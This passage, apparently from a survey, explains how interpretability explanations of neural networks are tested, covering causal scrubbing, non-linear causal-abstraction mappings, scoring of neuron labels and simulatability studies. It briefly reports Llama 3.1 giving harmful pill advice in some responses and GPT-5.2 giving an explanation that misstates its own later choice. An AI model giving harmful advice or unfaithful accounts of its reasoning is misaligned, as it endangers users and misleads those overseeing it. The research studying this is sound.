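2. Choose another random input for which D should also be "true", such as (8, 0, 4). For this input, A should be "true" and B "false".
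3. Compute A's activation from any input whose first number is above 3, and B's from any input whose second number is 3 or less. These inputs can be different.
4. Compute C's activation from a random input. Do the same for anything else that should not matter, such as the second and third numbers where they feed into A.
5. Let D compute its output from all these replacements at once, and compare it with the right answer for the reference input.

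Researchers repeat this for many reference inputs and average the loss, which measures how badly the network does. Redwood Research converted the loss into a percentage for its first test:

performance preserved = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the intact network's loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is the loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled among the inputs. The score is 100% if the replacements don't increase the loss and 0% if they increase it to L_shuffled.

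The first test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis had three claims. The first was that two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The second described how the first two heads get their information, and the third described how the remaining head gets its information.

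| Claims tested | Performance preserved |
|---|---|
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific, because each added detail allows more replacements. Testing the full hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 different inputs in one run. Causal scrubbing is therefore a demanding standard, which Gao and colleagues did not fully meet with their weight-sparse circuits.

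The second test concerned induction, in which a model predicts "B" after "A" because "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Redwood Research studied it in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the usual account, a head in the second layer attends to an earlier position whose previous token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. When tested, this account preserved only 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised it to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more of the first layer's output at the current position. They also accounted for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. These changes raised the score to 86%, showing that the simple account had described part of the mechanism correctly but missed much of what the model does.

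The meaning of such percentages is less clear. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote in a comment that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. Shlegeris could not say whether a low score meant that an explanation was mostly right with small omissions or basically wrong. In a later comment, Shlegeris reported mediocre results on IOI and said the method was part of why the team stopped working on interpretability. Shlegeris now recommends judging work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

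### How a false or vague hypothesis can pass

A high score is also hard to interpret, because a vague hypothesis can score well by permitting few replacements. A researcher could claim that every part of the network matters and depends on the whole input in its own way. Almost nothing could be replaced, so performance would barely change. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about causal abstraction, noting that any circuit is trivially a faithful interpretation of itself. A score of 72% for a detailed hypothesis can therefore be more informative than 88% for a vaguer one.

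False hypotheses can also pass, because causal scrubbing tests only which inputs a part treats as equivalent. If two properties always occur together in the data, it can't show which one the part detects, so the hypothesis that the "inv" detector detects "invoice" would pass.

A hypothesis can also score better by leaving out parts of the model that hurt performance. For example, if a hypothesis treats the IOI circuit's negative name movers as irrelevant, replacing their activations may improve the model's answers and hide losses caused by errors elsewhere in the hypothesis.

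Independent replacements can even remove harmful noise. Suppose two parts each add an error of +1 or −1, and in the intact model their errors always have the same sign. The total error is then +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If the hypothesis wrongly treats the errors as unrelated, the test draws them from different inputs, so they cancel half of the time and the variance falls to 2. The false hypothesis looks better because the test has removed a correlation that was harming the model.

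Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whichever details to the hypothesis change the score most. For example, an adversary could restore the link between the two errors, which would lower performance again. This would expose important omissions, but separating properties that always occur together would still require new data.

### When the mapping is unrestricted

Researchers who use distributed alignment search usually allow only rotations or similar linear mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched to almost any network that performs it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

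- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite strings of text do.
- The activations at each layer are different for every input, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The addition network shows roughly why this works. Suppose the activations at some layer identify the whole input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the input as [1, 3, 5], compute that setting S to 9 should give 14, and set the activations to values that make the later layers output 14. The swap succeeds however the network adds, because the mapping has done the addition.

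The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn mappings with reversible neural networks. They began with small networks trained to compare two pairs of inputs, the same kind of task as in the hand-built example. With linear mappings, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer for two of the algorithms, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear mappings, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex mapping reached over 80% even on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

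One algorithm tested for indirect object identification (IOI) has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A researcher who saw only this figure would conclude that an untrained model had learned the algorithm.

Accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training, so the mapping had apparently memorised facts about particular names. In the comparison task, accuracy for a third algorithm stayed at about 50% under every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping network was too small for that algorithm.

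They conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks store information. A linear mapping may miss variables that are stored non-linearly, while a more flexible one may succeed by doing the computation itself. They see no principled way to balance the mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They distinguish between implementing an algorithm and being explained by it. They say a network implements an algorithm if some mapping makes the two agree under interventions, however complicated the mapping is. Such a mapping gives researchers real control, because they can use it to find which change inside the network will have the effect the algorithm predicts. Geiger and his colleagues therefore accept that one network implements many algorithms,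 including some that seem absurd.

They argue that a good explanation has to do more, because researchers almost always want to know what the model will do beyond a fixed list of inputs, either on new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child is shown two pairs of shapes or faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child does this by checking whether the items in each pair are the same and then comparing the results, the same method should work for pairs of arrows. A mapping that works only for the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

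The failure on new names supports the argument of Geiger, Harding and Icard. They also cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task. But Geiger, Harding and Icard overstate how hard the unwanted mappings are to find when they write that multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of only one of the three algorithms in the comparison task. Sutter and colleagues' reversible networks learned near-perfect mappings for the other two, and for IOI.

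Researchers testing whether a mapping generalises must also choose which new inputs to use. The IOI mappings worked on new prompts with familiar names but not on prompts with unfamiliar ones, so it is too vague to say only that a mapping generalises. A report needs to state how the test data differed from the data used to fit the mapping.

### Which mappings to allow

The safest option is to fix the mapping in advance. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) simplifies networks by keeping some neurons and replacing the rest with constants or with linear functions of the neurons kept. Each neuron in the simplified network corresponds to the same neuron in the original, so there is no learned mapping that could add a computation of its own. But a fixed mapping will miss variables spread across overlapping sets of neurons. In a network trained on the comparison task, an earlier search through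 separate sets of neurons failed to find the variables, but a rotation revealed them.

Linear mappings are a reasonable default for language models. A later layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so it can easily use information that a linear mapping can read. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although Csordás and colleagues (2024) had found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues tested a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the largest they used. The accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly as the model's own ability did during training, whereas an eight-layer non-linear mapping was nearly perfect from the start. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also do part of the task.

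A non-linear mapping is harder to defend than a linear one, but banning non-linear mappings would rule out true explanations of models that store information non-linearly. A non-linear mapping should at least work on content absent from its training, such as new names or a different task, and score much worse when trained from scratch on copies of the model with random weights. The IOI mappings fail both tests. Linear mappings should be tested the same way, and Feucht and colleagues' swaps between months and addition are a good example of testing on new content.

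Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't rule out a mapping contrived to pass. Requiring separate activations for each variable and intervening on the parts the explanation leaves out make such a mapping harder, but not impossible, to construct.

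## How are written descriptions of neurons and features scored?

Most interpretability reports give each part of the network a short label, such as "fires on legal terms", and explain the behaviour through these labels rather than through an algorithm that researchers could test by swapping activations. The labels are usually based on a few texts on which the part is most active, and language models increasingly write them.

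One wrong label can lead to wrong predictions even if the rest of an explanation is true. Suppose a report says a chatbot refuses to review contracts because a neuron that fires on legal terms feeds a part that produces refusals. Ablating the neuron stops the refusals, so the neuron does contribute to them. But if it actually responds to words in capital letters, which are common in contracts, someone relying on the report would wrongly expect a refusal for a legal question typed in lower case and no refusal for a recipe typed in capitals. The risk of error also grows with the number of labels. If each label in a five-step explanation has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

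### Simulating a neuron from its description

OpenAI researchers introduced the first large-scale way to score labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the model in the IOI study. The test has three steps:

1. An explainer model reads some texts with the neuron's activation marked on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on.
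2. A simulator model reads the description and a set of texts without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is an invented example with five tokens and two candidate descriptions:

| | The | judge | signed | the | contract | Score |
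|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "legal terms" | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0.86 |
| Predicted from "agreements" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.97 |

The first score is a fraction. Its numerator is 56, which comes from subtracting each row's average (2 for the true activations, 4 for the predictions), multiplying the results token by token and adding them up. Its denominator is the square root of 48 × 88, where 48 and 88 are the two rows' sums of squared differences from their averages. "Agreements" is the better description, but "legal terms" still scores 0.86 despite being badly wrong about "judge". Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions at exactly half the true values would score 1.

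OpenAI's summary of the project, which AI Singapore (2024) republished, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by humans. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and used them to revise its explanation, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more.

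Anthropic's natural language autoencoders apply a similar idea to whole activations and train on the score. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this training does not directly reward faithful text.

### High scores for wrong descriptions

Even the few high-scoring explanations were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 300 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 and tested whether each neuron activates on everything its explanation covers and on nothing else.

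One study used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit each neuron's description and put each into a sentence. It also searched a large corpus for other text that activates the neuron. Precision, the share of fitting phrases that activate the neuron, falls when the description is too broad. Recall, the share of activating phrases that fit the description, falls when the description is too narrow. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. For example, one neuron was described as firing on days of the week, but it did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence and did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

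Part of the reason is that Bills and colleagues computed each score on ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if one of the ten texts contains "2001". If 1 in 1,000 texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description would nearly always get a perfect score, even though its precision is only 0.50.

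Among the 300 neurons, all of which had high simulation scores, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with the combined measure of precision and recall. A description that scores 0.95 is therefore no more trustworthy than one that scores 0.80, though the score may still be useful across a wider range. The test is also strict about recall, since it counts any activation above zero, however weak.

Huang and colleagues also combined several neurons with similar descriptions, using a probe to predict from their activations whether a phrase fits the description. The probe scored 0.73 with 16 such neurons and 0.69 with 16 randomly chosen ones. Reporting only the 0.73 would overstate how much the descriptions contributed, because the probe scores nearly as high on neurons chosen without them.

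In a second set of tests, the researchers checked whether the model uses the neuron as its description implies. For a "years" neuron, the prompt might be "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the neuron's value with its value from a prompt about a different year, which is called an interchange intervention, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that prompt. They found little or no such effect, even for the most confident explanations.

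That result is weaker evidence against the descriptions than the first, because a neuron could contribute to the answer along with fifty others and still fail to change it alone, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit illustrate. But it does mean that we can't take "this neuron represents years" to mean that changing the neuron will change the year.

### Detection scores and FADE

Simulation requires a prediction for every token. Detection scoring takes less compute because a judge model reads the description and a mixture of texts, then predicts only which texts activate the feature. If half of them do, random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50%.

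A description's score depends heavily on which non-activating texts are included in the test. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "contract" but is described as responding to "legal terms". If the other texts are recipes and football reports, an evaluator can easily use the description to pick out the texts about contracts, and the description gets a perfect score. The test would show that the description is too broad only if it included a near miss, such as a text about a court case that doesn't mention contracts.

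The FADE framework (Puri et al., 2025) has four measures for different errors. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) uses three of them: clarity, responsiveness and purity. The fourth, faithfulness, is a causal check.

| Measure | Test | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes new texts from the description alone. Do they activate the feature more than control texts do? | The description is too vague or simply wrong |
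| Responsiveness | Do real texts that fit the description reliably activate the feature? | The description is too broad |
| Purity | Does the description separate real texts with high activations from those with low ones? | The feature also responds to something the description leaves out |
| Faithfulness | When researchers strengthen or weaken the feature, does the concept become more or less common in the model's output? | The feature goes along with the concept but does not promote it |

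If a neuron activates on "contract" and on tennis scores, the description "contracts" would score well on clarity and responsiveness, because texts about contracts activate the neuron, but badly on purity, because tennis scores activate it too. The description "legal terms" would also score lower on responsiveness, because other legal terms don't activate the neuron. An average of the four measures would not show which scores were low.

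None of the first three measures shows that the model learned the feature, so labels, like circuits, need to be compared with those from randomised networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends its warning to sparse autoencoders, a popular method for extracting features.

### Labelling whole graphs automatically

Labels matter most in reports that combine many of them, such as attribution graphs. An attribution graph maps which neurons or features influenced the model's output on a prompt, and how they influenced one another. To make the graph readable, researchers sort neurons or features with similar roles into groups called supernodes and label each group. Doing this by hand can take an hour or two per graph.

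Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the work for Llama 3.1 8B. Their system writes two descriptions of each group, one of the earlier tokens that drive it and one of the next tokens it makes more or less likely. A simulator then predicts both from the descriptions, and the score is again a correlation. They compared the system with a human expert on eight hand-picked groups from the circuit that answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Descriptions of what drives the groups scored 0.78 for the human and 0.77 for the system. Descriptions of their effects on the next token scored 0.65 for the human and 0.81 for the system. The comparison favoured the system, because Arora and colleagues kept the best of its 20 attempts as measured by the same score.

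Ablation gave independent support for some labels. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating another group, labelled "capital city first token", made the model answer "Texas" instead.

A simpler approach also works on this task. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini a list of feature descriptions from Gemma 2 and asked it to sort them into groups, which cost 3 to 61 cents per graph. GPT-5 mini produced a group for the hidden middle step, such as Texas in the Dallas question, in 97 of 100 questions that had one. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

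They compared their groups with human ones on 15 graphs. The figures below are for the version that sorted the 100 most influential features:

| | Picking the 5 texts out of 10 that activate the group | Picking the 1 feature out of 10 that belongs to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 82.1% | 83.1% |
| Human groups | 81.8% | 66.6% |
| Random groups | 54.7% | 22.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 10% |

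The first column is the better evidence because it checks the labels against texts that activate the features. In the second, the judge sees only a group's description and ten feature descriptions, so it tests whether the descriptions fit together. A language model that sorts by wording should do well on this test even if the descriptions are false.

Patel and colleagues found that on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had established. They present their method as a way to generate hypotheses, which seems right.

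### Goodfire's case for readable neurons

For several years, many researchers thought labeling individual neurons was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Much of the field therefore turned to learned features.

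OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, now disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the company Goodfire in October 2026. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

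The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different measures, so not all of the increase reflects progress. The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation can be before an auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide.

The more precise evidence is in Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron, where GPT-4 had only read a few examples. A judge model then used the descriptions in three tests:

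- **Detection.** It predicted whether a neuron would activate in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation.** It predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put these predictions into the model in place of the real values. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone after ablating the neuron.
- **Synthesis.** It wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

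The simulation test improves on Bills and colleagues' correlation because it measures how much errors in the predicted activations affect the model's loss. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible replacement could undo 0.08 of that. A score of 73% means that the predicted activations undo about 0.058. The test also measures something different from Huang and colleagues' test on years, since a neuron can measurably lower the loss across many texts without being able to change any answer alone. The synthesis test resembles FADE's clarity measure. The 95% result is the least informative of the three, because random text is the easiest comparison.

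Other work supports parts of the case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that superposition in both the neurons and the residual stream would create too much interference.

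The objections are mostly about how far the results generalise. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability for surprising behaviour, so the descriptions should be tested on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests that just reading the prompt is a good baseline, and that an explanation should tell you more than that about what the model will do.

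Another objection concerns sparsity. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected MLP blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%, so only a small share of those neurons matters much on any token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results don't contradict the claim that each neuron is readable, but a person could not read 286,000 labels for a single token, even if they were all accurate. A labelling study to test the 90% figure is still to come.

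### Labels drawn from the strongest activations

Most labels are based on the few texts that activate the neuron most, and those texts can be unrepresentative. Suppose that in a million tokens a neuron has an activation of 9 on ten uses of "habeas corpus" and 0.5 on 5,000 commas. The ten strong activations add up to 90 and the weak ones to 2,500, so a label based on the top ten describes less than 4% of the neuron's total activation.

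Real neurons seem to be less extreme than this. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But the top 3% of a billion tokens is 30 million tokens, so five or ten examples are a tiny sample. One of their neurons responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes, which a small sample could easily miss. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and the steam engines of the period.

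Looking only at the token where a neuron fires can also miss the causes and effects of its activation. Arora and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the cause was often further back. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position in the text than the prediction itself.

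Knowing when a neuron fires also doesn't tell you what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds "John" to the output for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the Evangelist. Its automated description covers when it activates and doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of inputs, but its effect on the output is coherent.

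### From good labels to an account of behaviour

Most of these scores concern a part's activations, and a reader who could predict every activation might still not be able to predict the model's outputs. In the email network, a reader with accurate labels for the "invoice" detector and the unknown-sender detector still wouldn't know from the labels whether the network needs both detectors to be active or just one.

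Labels can also be accurate but cover features that account for only some of the behaviour. To avoid paying to label irrelevant features, Chen and colleagues first select those that matter to the task. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive. With 50 feature activations per prompt, their best selection for IOI had a faithfulness score of 0.30 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.34 in Gemma 2 2B. With 200, the scores were 0.43 and 0.55, so even perfect labels for all 200 would leave about half of the behaviour unexplained.

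Descriptions give similarly mixed results when used for a practical task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A label can fit the correlation between a group of neurons and a model's behaviour but wrongly predict the effect of switching that group off. The clearest example is ADAG's analysis of a prompt that led Llama 3.1 to give harmful advice about pills in 28% of responses. The system labelled one group of neurons "medication safety deflection" and another "unsafe pill advice framing". Across variants of the prompt, harmful advice became rarer as the first group's contribution grew and more frequent as the second's grew, as the labels suggest.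 But when Arora and colleagues switched off the first group, harmful advice fell to 0%, and when they switched off the second, it rose to 56%.

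## Does an explanation help an AI reader predict the model's behaviour?

The simulation scores for labels concern a single part of the network. Researchers can also test simulatability for the whole model by giving an explanation to a reader, now usually another language model, and counting how many of the model's outputs the reader predicts correctly.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output for a new input, for example whether the email network will flag a new email. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input with the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do when that input changes. For example, the reader might see a flagged email with the explanation "it contains the word 'invoice'",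 then predict whether the network would still flag the email if "invoice" became "bill".

In both versions, the reader's accuracy means little without a comparison. If the network flags 10% of emails, a reader that always answers "not flagged" is right 90% of the time, so 90% accuracy with an explanation could mean the explanation was useless. Researchers therefore need a second reader that gets the same inputs and outputs but no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that an earlier test of counterfactual simulation in language models measured accuracy only with explanations.

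### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues score explanations by how far they close the gap between the comparison reader and a perfect one:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

NSG stands for Normalized Simulatability Gain, and A is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. Suppose a reader correctly predicts the network's verdict on 80 of 100 altered emails without explanations and on 85 with them. NSG is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so the explanations removed a quarter of the errors. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected ten predictions and spoiled five. A score of 0 means no benefit, 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations misled the reader. If the reader was already right on 98 emails, one more correct prediction would give an NSG of 0.5, so the score is unreliable when the reader is nearly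 perfect without explanations.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions from seven public datasets and explained its answers. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For each of 7,000 pairs of questions, five other models acted as readers. They received the answer to one question and predicted the answer to the other.

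The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. In most of the datasets, both questions used real records, because artificial edits can produce patients who make no medical sense. If the questions are too different, explaining one answer may not help a reader predict the other. For example, if a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving their weights, a reader still can't tell whether it would say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that also depends on the weight it would give for the bill.

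On average, every model's explanations helped the reader predict its behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). Averaged across models, NSG ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

No reader could have reached an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum for two models by calculating the score of a reader who always predicts the model's most common answer to each question. The maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose NSG was 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose NSG was 34.9%. For both models, the explanations gave readers less than half of the possible benefit.

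Some explanations can also mislead readers even when explanations improve predictions on average. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would carry on again.

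### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible reasoning about the question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Family explained | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
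| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than those from another family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is statistically clear, but another family's explanation still provides 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the NSG therefore can't be evidence that an explanation reports what happened inside the model being explained. It could come from ways of judging patients or employees that many models share.

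Hong and Roth found a similar pattern for chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Llama 3's reasoning raised a reader's accuracy at predicting Llama 3 by 24.0 points, and its accuracy at predicting other models by an average of 18.2 points.

### Comparing explanations and follow-up questions

Hong and Roth also compared several kinds of explanation. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Some explanations were attributions, which identify the parts of the passage that most affected the answer. The table shows the change in the percentage of answers predicted exactly.

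| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and its key words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's justification, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

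The fluent version helped the AI reader predict the model's behaviour much less than a plain template quoting the most influential sentence did. Single words gave the reader too little context.

The large gains from chains of thought are partly due to overlap between the questions. In one example, the model's reasoning includes the observation that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question asks when that office was founded. The reader needs little understanding of the model to predict that it will decline to answer. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the explained models, and chains of thought were the only explanations that consistently helped with this too. That result is harder to attribute to leaked answers alone.

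*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared ways of altering questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The explained models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Language models wrote some of the altered questions. Others followed fixed rules: swapping a key term for a related one, changing "all" to "some", overturning an assumption, or adding background facts.

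Explanations helped the weaker reader more, raising its accuracy by about 31 points on average, compared with about 15 for the stronger reader. The recipes also ranked differently for the two readers. The weaker reader's largest gains came most often from swapping a key term, while changing words like "all" was among the best recipes for the stronger one. When facts were added, the stronger reader had less to gain from an explanation because it already predicted 62.7% of the answers without one, compared with 40.5% for the weaker reader. Unlike in the study of Wikipedia passages, chains of thought were no better than justifications written afterwards.

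An accuracy of 40.5% on yes-or-no questions is below the 50% expected from chance, probably because readers could decline to guess, which counted against them. Explanations may therefore have raised accuracy partly by making readers more willing to guess. In the same study, 28 human readers became more confident but gained only 2 points in accuracy.

Hong and Roth suggest that the recipes with the largest gains make the most informative tests. That may be true for ranking explanations, but a researcher who chose questions where explanations help most would overstate how useful explanations are in general.

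### When the reader solves the task itself

AI readers can also predict well by ignoring the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with text classifiers, such as ones that sort biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. They gave language models attributions, written justifications or concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's internal computations as concepts such as "dentistry, teeth". The readers then had to predict the classifier's labels for new texts.

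One comparison reader saw only a task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions, yet it scored over 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a reader has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A reader can do this without information about the classifier because a text that misleads one model often misleads another.

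Poché and colleagues propose that the readers mostly take a shortcut: they classify the text themselves, and the explanation changes few of their answers. Several results fit this hypothesis:

- Explanations gave small gains over the matching comparison readers for three of the four language models tested. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the reverse.
- For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with terms like "teeth" and "board-certified". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a concept that counts against "dentist". Both scored 0.712.
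- Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.
- Telling the reader explicitly to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

The explanations may have contained little useful information, so these results do not prove that readers ignored them. The readers were also fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason step by step, so a stronger reader might behave differently.

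One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the reader has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1", but explanations can then score well by giving the names away. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that lists the name of the predicted class as its only concept. For a biography that the classifier labels "Class 0", the explanation would be "surgeon". This contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real concept method they tested. Removing the exact names from explanations would not solve the problem, because synonyms would give them away too.

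Poché and colleagues recommend five controls:

- Include many of the model's mistakes in the test, since these distinguish it from any other competent model.
- Test an empty explanation that only leaks the labels, and require real explanations to beat it.
- Use several language models as readers, favour the better ones and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
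- Choose new or difficult tasks that readers cannot easily solve from what they already know.

Counterfactual simulation avoids one form of leakage. Both readers already know the model's original answer, so an explanation that only repeats it can't raise the score. But an explanation can still teach a weak reader about the task, which would help it predict any competent model. Mayne and colleagues' swap between model families is a good check for this.

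### Readers trained from scratch

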